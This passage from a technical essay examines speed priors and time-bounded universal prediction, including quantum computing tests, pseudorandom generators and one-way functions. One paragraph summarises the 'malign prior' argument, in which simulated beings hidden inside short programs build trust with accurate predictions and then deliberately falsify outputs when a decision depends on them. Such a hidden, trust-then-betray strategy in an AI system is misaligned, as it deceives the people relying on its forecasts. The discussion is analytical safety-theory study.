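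Vovk's predictor has no guarantee for a source that needs more time than the chosen polynomial allows. S_Kt covers every polynomial, but by the argument above, no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues prefer S_Kt for its generality and, like Schmidhuber, regard the choice of a polynomial as arbitrary. But the choice is less arbitrary for a predictor with a known budget, because the budget limits how long its programs can run.

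*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives a quantum algorithm that computes a speed prior, restricted to programs of a fixed length, quadratically faster than the classical method. A task that takes 2^60 steps classically would need about 2^30. The same number of steps can therefore cover programs about twice as long, but the time still grows exponentially with program length. The paper also gives reasons to suspect that computing the speed prior is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If so, an exponential quantum speedup is unlikely.

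A survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, covers related research on how hard it is to tell whether a string has a short program that runs within a given time. An efficient way to estimate this could make some time-limited forms of Solomonoff's method efficient too. But the survey also explains that learning in such general settings is intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures hold. Some results about Kolmogorov complexity can also fail when programs have a time limit. For example, without a limit, a string x contains about as much information about a string y as y does about x, but this symmetry can fail with one.

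### Programs and the predictions they make

A speed prior penalizes individual programs for their running time, and many programs can make the same predictions. For example, writing 1 for each odd Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...) and 0 for each even one gives 110 repeated forever. One program computes each Fibonacci number by a naive recursion that repeatedly recomputes smaller ones, which takes more than 10^20 steps for the hundredth bit. Another just prints 110 over and over. A speed prior gives the slow program almost no weight, but the sequence still has a high probability because the fast program also produces it.

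A slow program for a set of predictions therefore gives only an upper limit on their penalty. Suppose a scientific theory requires multiplying two matrices with a million rows and columns. The schoolbook method takes about 2 × 10^18 steps, which gives a penalty of about 61 bits. Hutter mentions a known method whose time grows as n^2.81, which would reduce the penalty by about 5 bits, ignoring its constant factor. He adds that nobody knows whether a method exists that takes on the order of n² log n steps, which would reduce it by about 17 bits. The prior's value already includes every method that exists, known or not, so an estimate based on the best known program will put the penalty too high if a better one exists.

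The time charge also depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of bits to every program's length, but it can increase running time by more than a constant factor. Filan and colleagues assume only that their machine can simulate others with a polynomial slowdown. If one machine needs the square of another's running time, each program's time charge doubles. In the earlier example, with program lengths unchanged, p's charge would rise from 40 bits to 80 and q's from 10 to 20. Schmidhuber's prior would then favour q by a factor of 2^20 instead of favouring p by 2^10.

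### Predictions with no fastest program

A hypothesis's computing time cannot always be defined as the running time of the fastest program that makes its predictions. A theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967 implies that some computable predictions have no fastest program, even if one ignores constant factors. For any program that makes them, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. The improvement can be as large as one likes, provided it is computable. For example, one can require each new program to take less than the square root, or even the logarithm, of the previous program's time.

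The faster programs also get longer, so the Levin complexity of the predictions so far is still well defined. Suppose each program in such a series is 50 bits longer than the one before and runs in the square root of its time. At some point in the record, the first program needs 2^1,024 steps, the second 2^512, the third 2^256, and so on. Leaving out the length of the first program, which they all share, the sums of length and log₂ running time are as follows.

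| Program | Extra length | log2 of running time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Second | 50 | 512 | 562 |
| Third | 100 | 256 | 356 |
| Fourth | 150 | 128 | 278 |
| Fifth | 200 | 64 | 264 |
| Sixth | 250 | 32 | 282 |

The fifth program has the best trade-off between length and running time at this point. Once the record is long enough that the first program needs 2^1,048,576 steps, the fifteenth does. No program stays the best forever, so we can't assign the hypothesis a single running time. The speed priors are still well defined, because they add up the programs for each finite string separately. But we can't use a simpler scheme that gives every set of predictions one permanent time penalty, based on its fastest program.

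The functions in Blum's proof are artificial, and nobody has shown that a serious scientific hypothesis behaves this way. For many ordinary tasks, people know a program that is close to the fastest possible. Hutter avoids Blum's theorem by considering only programs that provably compute the right function and have a provable limit on their running time. His algorithm searches through proofs while running the program with the best limit found so far. It takes at most about five times that program's proven limit, plus the time needed to calculate the limit and search for the proof. The search time doesn't grow with the input, but it roughly doubles with every bit of the proof, and his upper limit for a 1,000-bit proof is more than 10^300 steps.

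## How heavily running time should count, and what physics suggests

A predictor can use a speed prior just to save computation, without assuming that fast programs are more likely to be true. Schmidhuber makes the stronger claim that a computation with limited resources produces the observable world, so a fast program is more likely than a slow one to be the real source of the data. If he is right, physics experiments might show signs of such a computation.

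### The resource-limited universe

Solomonoff assumed only that the data come from a computable probability distribution, which could include real coin tosses. Schmidhuber assumes that a deterministic program computes the data themselves. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who has large but limited resources and wants to simulate every possible universe. The programmer would run FAST, the most efficient way to do this. An observer in one of these universes knows that the programmer's resources have lasted long enough to compute her, but not how much longer they will last. Schmidhuber thinks she should treat computations as less probable in proportion to the resources they need, since people are less willing to pay for a search as it gets more expensive.

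*Speed Prior*, an undated Serious Science lecture, supports this with the files on an ordinary computer. Most take microseconds to compute, a few take hours, and very few take days. But those files belong to people who dislike waiting, so the comparison helps only if whoever is running the universe dislikes waiting too. A programmer who wanted to see living observers might devote all the available computing time to slow universes. The programmer might also have a quantum computer, which would change how much computation everything in physics requires.

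One of Schmidhuber's predictions is that the universe has at most a 2^(−n) chance of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far, if each moment takes about the same amount of computation. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so the chance that it reaches 14 trillion years would be at most about one in a thousand. The prediction uses no evidence about stars or galaxies. It comes from the same effect that implies, under a speed prior, that a run of 0s will probably stop. Schmidhuber admits that nobody can verify the prediction.

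### Hidden patterns in random events

Schmidhuber predicts that a short, fast pseudorandom generator determines when a neutron decays, which physicists treat as truly random, and that the same generator may link the decays of neutrons far apart. He expects similar patterns in spin measurements of entangled particles, whose results are correlated even at a distance. No such generator is known as of 2026. Experiments on entangled particles have ruled out explanations in which each particle carries its own local instructions, but they don't refute his prediction, because he allowed for nonlocal patterns.

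It is also hard to say what evidence would refute Schmidhuber. The second billion bits of π look random, although a short program prints them. Gaps in the data can hide even a trivial pattern. Someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 may not guess that the full sequence counts from 1 to 100. Schmidhuber concedes that there is no known upper limit on how long it might take to find the program that generates the data.

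The prediction may also come from a quirk of his formula. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: on formally describable universes and measures* (2000), one participant objected that the speed prior gives a random string of n bits a probability of about 2^(−2n), where other priors give it about 2^(−n), and suspected that this was why it predicts pseudorandomness. The reply was that even the broadest priors give vanishing probability to a truly random universe, and that the speed prior adds only that the generator must be fast.

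The reply is correct about each individual random universe, but there are 2^n strings of n bits, and their combined weight matters. Under M, the fair coin keeps a fixed share of the weight as the record grows. Under S_Kt, the 2016 variant in which length counts once, its share falls roughly as 1/n. Under Schmidhuber's prior, it falls at least as fast as 2^(−n). For 1,000 random bits, the fair coin's handicap is about 10 bits under S_Kt and at least 1,000 under Schmidhuber's prior. The objector therefore seems to have been right, and a predictor using S_Kt has little reason to expect a hidden generator behind radioactive decay.

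### Quantum computers as a test

Quantum computers offer a more direct test. Their basic units, qubits, can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and a full description of n qubits can take 2^n numbers. In the lecture, Schmidhuber predicts that large general-purpose quantum computers, the kind that could break cryptographic codes, will not work well because they would use too much of the universe's computation. He says some more specialised machines may work, including those that simulate other quantum systems.

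No quantum computer has yet broken a code in practical use. Shor's algorithm is the standard quantum method for factoring large numbers, which would break many codes. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) describes experiments that factored 15 and 21, some of which relied on knowing the factors in advance. Claims of factoring larger numbers are based on circuits that only resemble Shor's. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) sets out a design for factoring numbers of the size used in real codes, but nobody has built a machine on that scale.

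So far the obstacle has been noise, and engineers are reducing it. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reports a system of 448 atoms with an error rate low enough that adding qubits reduces errors further. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that Quantinuum claimed in October 2026 that its 98-qubit machine made about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, versus 772 for an earlier Google chip. If the universe were short of computation, one might expect errors that resist correction as machines grow. These machines show no sign of such errors, but they are still small.

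Other experiments test whether quantum machines can do anything that classical computers cannot imitate. The machine runs a complicated circuit and produces samples from the circuit's output distribution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *2^n is exponential, but 2^50 is finite* that researchers aimed for about 50 qubits because a classical computer could still check the results, though with far more computing effort than the experiment itself.

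Classical methods have repeatedly caught up with quantum experiments. IBM (2026) announced in July that a 70-qubit experiment with the University of Chicago had put the field "firmly in the quantum advantage era". Others soon calculated the exact probabilities of its samples on classical machines. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, then described a 64-qubit version and estimated that current classical methods could not simulate it. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, used eight graphics processors to produce the same number of samples in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum machine. Their samples were also closer to the ideal distribution.

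For a different 70-qubit circuit, Qiu and colleagues found a method that takes about n · 2^(n/2) steps per sample, where n is the number of qubits. That is about 2 × 10^12 steps, compared with at least 2^70, or about 10^21, for a direct simulation. The time charge for one sample falls from 70 bits to 41. But the number of steps still grows exponentially with n, and the memory needed rises from 256 gigabytes at 70 qubits to 256 terabytes at 90.

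Good data can soon outweigh a logarithmic penalty on running time, even when no shortcut exists. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports running 61-qubit circuits for which calculating the probability of one output takes about 10^22 classical operations. If the samples were perfect, each would favour the quantum prediction over blind guessing by about 0.6 bits on average. Calculating the probabilities of 130 samples would take about 10^24 operations, a penalty of 80 bits, and the samples would supply about that much evidence. Noisy samples carry much less evidence, so a real machine would need many more.

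### What it would cost to simulate the universe

A commenter on *Efficient Induction* calls the speed prior "flat-out falsified by the observed extreme computational cost of physics", but physics doesn't falsify it if the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate is right. Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations. If the penalty for running t steps is log2 t bits, the penalty for 10^120 operations is about 400 bits, the length of about 50 characters of text. A theory can make that up with 400 correct predictions of bits that its rivals treat as coin tosses.

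But Lloyd was counting quantum operations. If a classical computer needs about 2^n steps to simulate n qubits, the running-time penalty is about n bits, or around 10^90 bits for the whole universe. No observer could collect enough evidence to outweigh that penalty, because her record of observations has to fit into the same 10^90 bits. A predictor that penalizes classical steps would therefore never come to favour a complete quantum simulation of the universe.

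Such a predictor could still forecast most experiments well. It would favour programs that treat small quantum systems exactly and approximate the rest, as physicists do. Its forecasts would go wrong where large numbers of particles are strongly entangled and no good approximation exists. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) gives electrons in two-dimensional materials as a case that can be hard to simulate classically.

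The same figures weaken Schmidhuber's prediction about breaking codes. A program that only has to print the right observations could use the best known classical attack on a 2,048-bit key, which takes roughly 2^112 steps, or 5 × 10^33. The prior penalizes total running time, so if the rest of the world already takes 10^120 steps, this calculation would add almost nothing to the penalty. The added penalty would be large only for a machine with more than about 400 nearly perfect qubits running a computation with no classical shortcut, because simulating it would take more than 2^400 steps, which exceeds the total for everything else.

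All this assumes that classical computers can't imitate quantum ones efficiently, which nobody has proved. *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* argues that if a world is less probable the longer it takes to run on a classical computer, then finding oneself in a world with quantum phenomena is evidence that classical computers can imitate them efficiently. (BQP and BPP are the classes of problems that quantum computers and ordinary computers with random numbers can solve efficiently.) The inference follows from the prior, but it seems odd to settle an open question in mathematics by choosing a prior. One could equally conclude that classical steps are the wrong thing to count.

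### A prior built from circuits

*Efficient Induction* proposes counting the parts of a circuit instead. In its first version, a hypothesis consists of an N-bit initial state of the universe and a circuit of M logic gates. At each tick, the circuit turns the N bits into K + N bits. The first K are the predictor's next observation, and the other N are the universe's new state. The weight of a hypothesis falls exponentially with the length of its description.

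This version fails because the description has to list every bit of the initial state. A universe of 10^30 bits would have a weight of about 2^(−10^30), even if it were completely uniform. So the post replaces the state and the circuit with two programs, one that outputs the initial state and another that outputs the circuit. If the laws of physics are the same everywhere, the second program only has to describe the gates for one location and repeat them at every point.

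The description is now short, but its length doesn't measure how much computation the universe needs. The author thinks an explicit limit on the circuit's size relative to the universe's is doomed to fail, and prefers to add a penalty to the prior. A simple choice is log2 M bits for a circuit with M gates. The penalty is then about 100 bits for 10^30 gates and about 103 bits for 10^31. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid multiplies the number of cells by eight, which adds three bits. The author thinks a penalty that grew any faster would make known physics look worse than stupid explanations of the same observations.

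The author prefers circuits to Turing machines because a Turing machine's running time depends on details unrelated to physics. The machine reads and writes on a tape, one cell at a time. If it stores a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points row by row, vertical neighbours are 1,000 cells apart, so a simple program may need about a billion moves to update a million points. A circuit has a wire between each pair of neighbours, and its size grows in proportion to the number of points.

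Whether a law counts as fast also depends on what its running time is compared with. Comparing it with the size of the universe makes a slow law look fast if the universe is padded with junk. If the comparison is with the number of observations, any law looks slow to an observer who appears billions of years after the beginning. The size of the circuit, which measures the work done in one tick, avoids both problems.

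A quantum universe would still get an enormous penalty if we counted ordinary logic gates, so the post counts quantum gates instead. If each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, about n quantum gates can update n qubits, and the penalty is about log2 n bits. For 10^90 qubits, the penalty is around 300 bits instead of 10^90. The author thinks this substitution is much less arbitrary than it looks.

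The substitution answers the objection from physics, but the penalty no longer measures how much computation a predictor with a classical computer would need to use the hypothesis. It can only express a belief about what kind of computation nature performs, which people formed by observing nature. Anyone designing such a prior in 1900 would have used classical gates. A commenter compares this to the early theory of computable functions, when every computable function seemed as if it might be primitive recursive, meaning roughly that a program can fix the length of each loop before starting it. Counterexamples such as the Ackermann function then forced a wider definition. The commenter thinks priors may need drastic revision again.

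### Caps and charges

The table compares three ways a predictor can penalise running time: a hard cap of 2^50 steps, a logarithmic penalty of log2 t bits for t steps, and a proportional penalty of one bit for every 2^30 steps.

| Steps the program needs | Hard cap | Logarithmic charge | Proportional charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | no charge | 20 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | no charge | 40 bits | 1,024 bits |
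| 2^60 (about a billion billion) | excluded | 60 bits | about a billion bits |
| 10^120 (Lloyd's estimate) | excluded | 399 bits | about 10^111 bits |

A penalty proportional to running time works much like a cap on the number of steps per observation. A program that predicts every bit correctly gains one bit per observation over the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips. If the penalty is one bit per 2^30 steps, a program that uses more than 2^30 steps per observation loses more than it gains and never catches up, however long the record. If the penalty is logarithmic in running time, a perfect predictor that uses a constant number of steps per observation always overtakes the coin-flip hypothesis eventually, because the penalty grows by only one bit each time the record doubles in length.

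A hard cap on running time describes what a machine can run. A proportional penalty suits a predictor that has to decide whether a better forecast justifies the extra computation. Neither is plausible as a belief about the world, because both in effect limit the size of the universe. Only the logarithmic penalty could reasonably serve as a belief, and even it needs quantum gates to accommodate quantum physics.

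A still gentler charge would accommodate quantum physics while counting classical steps. If the prior divides a program's weight by (log2 t)², the charge is 2 · log2(log2 t) bits. That is about 17 bits for a world of 10^120 steps and about 600 bits for a classical simulation of 10^90 qubits. So the objection from physics applies to the logarithmic charge on classical steps, not to every charge for time. But the gentler charge makes the prior much harder to calculate. Under the logarithmic charge, programs that take more than a million steps hold at most a millionth of the total weight. Under the gentler charge, a predictor would have to follow programs for 2^1,000 steps to get the same guarantee.

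A time charge may also reduce the weight of programs that simulate whole worlds with reasoning inhabitants. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* claims that M gives substantial weight to short programs of this kind. The inhabitants could work out that someone elsewhere is predicting with M, arrange for part of their world to output accurate predictions, and then change the output when an important decision depends on it. The post's guess is that specifying such a world takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. A time charge should count against it, since the inhabitants have to evolve, discover physics and simulate other worlds before they can predict anything. But according to the post, a world with very fast inhabitants might still dominate. The post also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that a program selected for speed can itself run slower programs. The logarithmic charge is small, and even 10^120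 steps add only about 50 bytes. It therefore removes such a world only if some harmless program predicts equally well and is less than about 50 bytes longer, and nobody has shown whether one exists.

### Rewarding speed alone

Even if running time is a reason to prefer a hypothesis, ranking hypotheses by speed alone can favor a table of stored answers over a program that computes them. Suppose the data are 1,000 multiplication problems with three-digit numbers, each followed by its answer. One program multiplies the numbers. It is 500 bits long and takes 1,000 steps per problem. Another stores all the problems and answers in a sorted table. At 40 bits per entry, the table takes up 40,000 bits, but finding an entry takes only about ten comparisons, or perhaps 200 steps.

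A prior that rewards speed alone favours the table, which has no entry for problem 1,001. One could add an entry, but a table with the wrong answer runs just as fast as one with the right answer. If answers are 20 bits long, there are about a million possible tables, and speed gives no reason to prefer any of them, so the predictor has learned nothing about multiplication even though it has fitted all its data.

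The speed priors avoid this because they also penalise length. With a logarithmic time penalty, the total penalty is about 520 bits for the multiplication program and about 40,000 for the table. Each new problem adds 40 bits to the table but does not lengthen the multiplication program. Storing some answers can still be worthwhile when time is short, which is why schoolchildren memorise the products up to 12 × 12 and use long multiplication for everything else.

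## Why a hypothesis that is cheap to run can be hard to find

A speed prior penalizes the multiplication program for the steps it takes to multiply, but not for the computation needed to find it. The program is 500 bits long, so a predictor that tried programs in order of length would have to try about 2^500 others first. With any realistic amount of computation, such a search reaches only programs of a few dozen bits. A cleverer search can find much longer programs, and people didn't discover long multiplication by blind enumeration.

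Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, imagines running a time-limited version of Solomonoff's method on the largest supercomputer, with 50 years of stock prices as its data. The predictor tries many programs but runs out of time before it finds one that reproduces the prices. The search method might be at fault, or stock prices might have no short program. Cryptography provides a clearer example, because a short and fast program certainly exists and there is good reason to think that no efficient method can find it.

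### A generator with a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. One common design uses a cipher, which scrambles a message with a secret key. The generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key, and outputs the results in order. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note that Jax, a software library for numerical computing, makes its random numbers this way.

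Suppose the seed has 128 bits, the generator's code has 2,000 bits, and printing a million bits takes about 2^30 steps, or roughly a second on a laptop. The losses of various predictors over the million bits are as follows.

| Predictor | Total log loss |
|---|---|
| One that knows the generator and the seed | 0 bits |
| A mixture of this generator's 2^128 possible outputs | at most 128 bits |
| The Solomonoff prior M | at most 2,128 bits |
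| The speed prior S_Kt | at most 2,158 bits |
| Any efficient predictor, if the generator is secure | about a million bits |

After 150 bits, the chance that at least one wrong seed still fits the data is about 1 in 4 million, so the mixture in the second row predicts the rest almost with certainty and incurs almost no further loss. Those 150 bits therefore contain all the information a predictor needs, but the obvious way to extract it is to try the seeds one by one, which could take 11 trillion years at 10^18 seeds a second.

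Cryptographers call a generator secure if no efficient algorithm can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no efficient algorithm can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance. An efficient algorithm that reliably guessed 51% of the bits would break the generator.

The definition averages over random seeds. A predictor with the right seed built in will forecast perfectly, but any given built-in seed has only a 2^(−128) chance of being right. The definition also describes what happens as seeds get longer, whereas security at exactly 128 bits depends on how much computation anyone can carry out.

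Putnam's argument also produces a sequence that a predictor can't learn, but his program has to run the predictor at every step, so it is always a little slower than the predictor. With a secure generator, a predictor could take a billion times as many steps as the generator and still do no better than guessing. The same generator also works against every efficient predictor, whereas Putnam's argument needs a new sequence for each one.

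Penalizing running time doesn't help, because the program that generates the sequence isn't slow. S_Kt penalizes it only 30 bits more than M does and forecasts the sequence very well, but those forecasts are hard to compute.

### One-way functions and universal prediction

Whether secure generators exist depends on whether one-way functions exist. A one-way function can be computed efficiently, but given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. An algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, at least for ordinary computers, because nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes from the product on such machines.

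The way to build a generator from a one-way function is easiest to see when the function only rearranges the strings of each length. The generator applies the function repeatedly, starting from the seed, and outputs one bit of information about each result. This must be a "hard-core" bit, which is easy to compute from a string but, given only the function's output on that string, is as hard to guess as the whole string is to recover. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later showed how to build a secure generator from any one-way function. Conversely, a secure generator is itself a one-way function from seeds to outputs, because anyone who could recover the seed could predict the bits.

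Levin points out in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that a pseudorandom string isn't random in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short seed produces it. But showing that a given string has such a seed may take an exhaustive search through the seeds.

No one has proved that one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) showed in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that efficient universal prediction depends on whether they do. If one-way functions exist, there are fast sources that no efficient algorithm can predict. If they don't, an efficient algorithm can predict nearly all records from any unknown source that generates its data in a known polynomial time. The average time needed for prediction is polynomially related to the average time needed to invert the hardest one-way function.

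Impagliazzo and Levin's predictor uses a time-limited version of M. Let M_T(x) be the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits and stopped after T steps, prints output that begins with x. Running the machine on random inputs is an impractical way to estimate M_T(x) for a long record x, because almost none of the inputs would make the machine print x. Impagliazzo and Levin instead turn the estimate into a problem of finding an input.

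Suppose one input in a thousand makes the machine print x. A random set of ten inputs probably contains no such input, while a set of ten thousand probably contains several. The size at which sets begin to contain one therefore gives a rough estimate of the probability. A short formula with random coefficients can define a set of 2^300 inputs as easily as a set of ten. If no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can find an input in the set that makes the machine print x without trying every input. In the paper's construction, for at least two thirds of the choices of coefficients, the size of the smallest set that contains such an input gives M_T(x) to within a factor of eight. The paper states that repeated estimates can be made as accurate as one likes, but leaves the detailed proofs for a later version.

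*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation as the ability, given the output of any fast random process, to sample coin tosses that might have produced it, with nearly the right probabilities. For example, if a process tosses three coins and outputs the number of heads, then for an output of 2 the sampler should return each of the three arrangements with two heads equally often. To forecast, a predictor samples coin tosses that fit the record so far and continues the process from there. By Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem, this is possible for every fast process exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

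Limited memory is less of an obstacle than limited time. Impagliazzo and Levin note that if the source uses S cells of memory, a predictor can compute the corresponding version of M with memory proportional to S. But the computation may take around 2^S steps.

### The shortest fast program

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, connected one-way functions directly to the search for short programs. They studied time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. They proved unconditionally that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard" on average over strings of n fair coin tosses. Mildly hard means that every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least some small fraction of strings, such as one in n².

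One half of the proof uses a function that takes a program, runs it for t steps, and returns the program's length and its output. Anyone who could invert this function could compute K^t(x) by using the inverse to look for a one-bit program that prints x, then a two-bit program, and so on until they found one. So if K^t is hard to compute, this function is hard to invert.

The other half starts from a generator whose outputs have short, fast programs. Random strings almost never do, so an algorithm for K^t could tell the two apart. But an algorithm that is right about most strings might still be wrong about all of the generator's outputs, because they are very rare. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness, which makes its outputs too common for the algorithm to get them all wrong.

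The equivalence also holds if the algorithm must produce the shortest program as well as its length, and it holds for rough estimates of the length. For 1,000-bit strings, always answering "1,000" is right to within about 10 bits for all but one string in a thousand, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. An efficient algorithm that did even slightly better than answering with the string's own length, for long enough strings, could break every one-way function.

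Most sequences a predictor meets are not fair coin tosses, so this theorem alone doesn't settle how hard prediction is. It is still relevant because complexity estimates can be turned into forecasts, as Goldberg and colleagues describe. A predictor can give more weight to continuations that keep the whole record compressible. If the record has a complexity of 130 bits when followed by a 0 and 150 bits when followed by a 1, the odds are about a million to one in favor of the 0.

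With a time limit, though, a short program no longer guarantees good forecasts. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) compares two measures of how much order an infinite sequence has: how far fast programs can compress it, and how quickly a gambler with an efficient strategy could make money betting on its bits. The two measures agree when there is no time limit. If one-way functions exist, they can differ under a polynomial time limit, as one would expect from the generator, whose output is highly compressible but gives the gambler no way to profit.

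### If no one-way function exists

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, worked out what an efficient predictor could do if one-way functions did not exist. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which many problems are hard on average but secure encryption is impossible. Nobody has ruled out that this is our world. Hirahara and Nanashima propose calling it "Learnabilica" because prediction there would be easy.

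Their source is any fast random process with a hidden starting state of s bits. It may change its state after each observation, so the observations need not be independent, and the predictor knows nothing about how the process works. They prove that an efficient algorithm can state probabilities within ε of the true ones, at all but a fraction δ of the time steps, after a number of observations of order

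s / (ε² · δ).

If s is 128 and ε and δ are both 0.1, this is 128,000 observations, ignoring a constant factor. An earlier method by Naor and Rothblum needed on the order of s/(ε⁴ · δ²) observations, or 128 million, and required the process to be known in advance.

The bound follows from the same regret argument as the bound for M. Let d be the length of the source's description, including its hidden state. The time-limited mixture has a total expected regret of order d bits, so the average over d/(ε² · δ) observations is about ε² · δ bits. So at most a fraction δ of the observations can have an expected regret above ε², and a standard inequality implies that the forecast probabilities at the other observations are off by at most about ε. The assumption that no one-way functions exist is needed only for the algorithm to calculate the mixture's forecasts.

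To guess labels instead of stating probabilities, Hirahara and Nanashima also have the predictor draw many samples and choose the most common one, because a single sample can be a worse guess. If the right label is 1 with probability 2/3, a guess drawn from the correct probabilities is right 5/9 of the time, while always guessing 1 is right 2/3 of the time.

Their algorithm can be slow for hidden states with high "computational depth", because its running time grows exponentially with depth. A string's depth is roughly how much harder it is to produce at random within t steps than without a time limit, measured in bits. The record of which of the first million programs halt is likely to be very deep, because short programs can print it eventually but probably not quickly. However, a fast random process almost never produces a deep string. The probability of a depth above k bits is at most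 about t/2^k, so with t at 2^30 steps, a depth above 60 bits has a probability of at most about one in a billion.

Hirahara and Nanashima, in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, later removed this exception under the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. The assumption would hold if the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check, were also easy to solve on average. Their algorithm then predicts the output of any unknown randomised program that runs for t steps, in time polynomial in t. It splits the record in two and forecasts how the second part continues, using a time-limited universal mixture that takes the first part as "advice". They prove that this avoids the deep strings, presumably because the early data supply the hidden information that would otherwise make the later data hard to analyse.

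*Learning with Simulators* (2026) uses a learner that needs approximate samples from the time-limited universal distribution but never calculates its probabilities. Drawing such a sample takes little computation, since one can toss coins and run the resulting program for t steps. But samples that agree with a long record are extremely rare, and Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 method needs them, which is why it relies on the absence of one-way functions.

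Few cryptographers expect one-way functions not to exist, so these algorithms matter mainly for the converse. If encryption is secure, no choice of prior, time penalty or search method can give an efficient predictor that learns every fast source. V_V, a commenter on Manfred's post, suspects that this is why general guarantees for flexible predictors such as neural networks are so much worse than the predictors' actual results. A guarantee that covers every learning task must also cover the intractable ones. The theorems don't show that weather records or stock prices are like the output of a cipher, and for most natural data nobody knows how much of the apparent noise comes from a short program.

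### When a larger class is easier to search

Considering fewer hypotheses sometimes makes a predictor's search much harder. The standard example comes from Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant, who studied the learning of logical rules in 1988.

Suppose each example has 100 yes-or-no features, and the true rule accepts an example if it meets every condition on at least one of three lists. Such a rule might accept applicants who are (employed and insured) or (retired and debt-free) or (studying and under 25). Pitt and Valiant proved that finding an OR of three ANDs that fits the data is as hard as an NP-complete problem, so an efficient learner that must answer in this form almost certainly doesn't exist.

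The task is easy for a learner that may answer in another form. By the distributive law, every OR of three ANDs is equivalent to an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three conditions. An applicant who satisfies the rule above must be (employed or retired or studying), and also (employed or retired or under 25), and so on for all eight ways to take one condition from each AND.

With 100 features, there are about 1.3 million possible clauses. The learner starts by requiring all of them and deletes every clause that an accepted example violates. The remaining rule therefore accepts every accepted example seen so far. It never accepts an example that the true rule rejects, because the true rule's clauses are never deleted.

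Learning with the larger class takes more data. Each AND can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it, so there are 3^300 rules of the original form, and picking one out takes about 475 bits. A rule in the larger class can include or omit each of the 1.3 million clauses, so picking one out takes about 1.3 million bits. For n features and an error rate of ε, the usual bounds on the number of examples grow as n/ε for the original class and n³/ε for the larger one.

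| | OR of three ANDs | AND of three-condition clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to specify a rule | about 475 | about 1.3 million |
| Examples for 1% error with 95% confidence | about 33,000 | about 91 million |
| Known search method | none that is efficient | delete violated clauses |

At a billion clause checks a second, the learner would process all 91 million examples in at most a day and a half. Trying all 3^300 rules in the small class would be infeasible. These sample sizes are enough for any source, and a learner may need far fewer examples for a particular one.

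So limited computing time isn't always a reason to choose a narrow class. It was a reason in the budgeted model selection of Agarwal and colleagues, where every class had a good fitting method and larger classes took longer to fit. Here only the large class has an efficient method, so a predictor with plenty of data and little computing time should choose it. With only 50,000 examples, the predictor is worse off. The data are enough to identify a rule in the small class, but the predictor can't find one, and the bound for the large class gives no useful guarantee yet.

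Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) point out that even an OR of two ANDs is hard to learn when the learner must output a hypothesis of the same form. Their learner is also allowed to output any efficient program, which avoids this problem. It predicts almost as well as the short hypothesis without finding it. For examples of 100 bits, a hidden state of 128 bits and an accuracy of 0.1, their bound on the program's length is of order 1.3 million bits.

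Finding the short hypothesis may be harder than predicting even in a world without one-way functions. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard to learn efficient programs when the learner's answer must be about as short as possible. If we live in Pessiland, a predictor could forecast well and still have no efficient way to find the simplest explanation of its data. This is a problem for someone who wants to know the simplest theory, but not for someone who wants a simplicity prior only for its forecasts.

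### What a time-limited observer can learn from data

The generator's million-bit output has low Shannon entropy and low Kolmogorov complexity. Its entropy is 128 bits, because only the seed is random. Finzi and colleagues wanted measures that reflect what a limited observer sees and that separate learnable structure from what looks like noise to that observer.

They consider probabilistic models, meaning programs that can both state the probability of any data set and generate samples, each within a time limit T. For a random source X, let P* be the program that minimises

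length of P + expected log loss of P on X.

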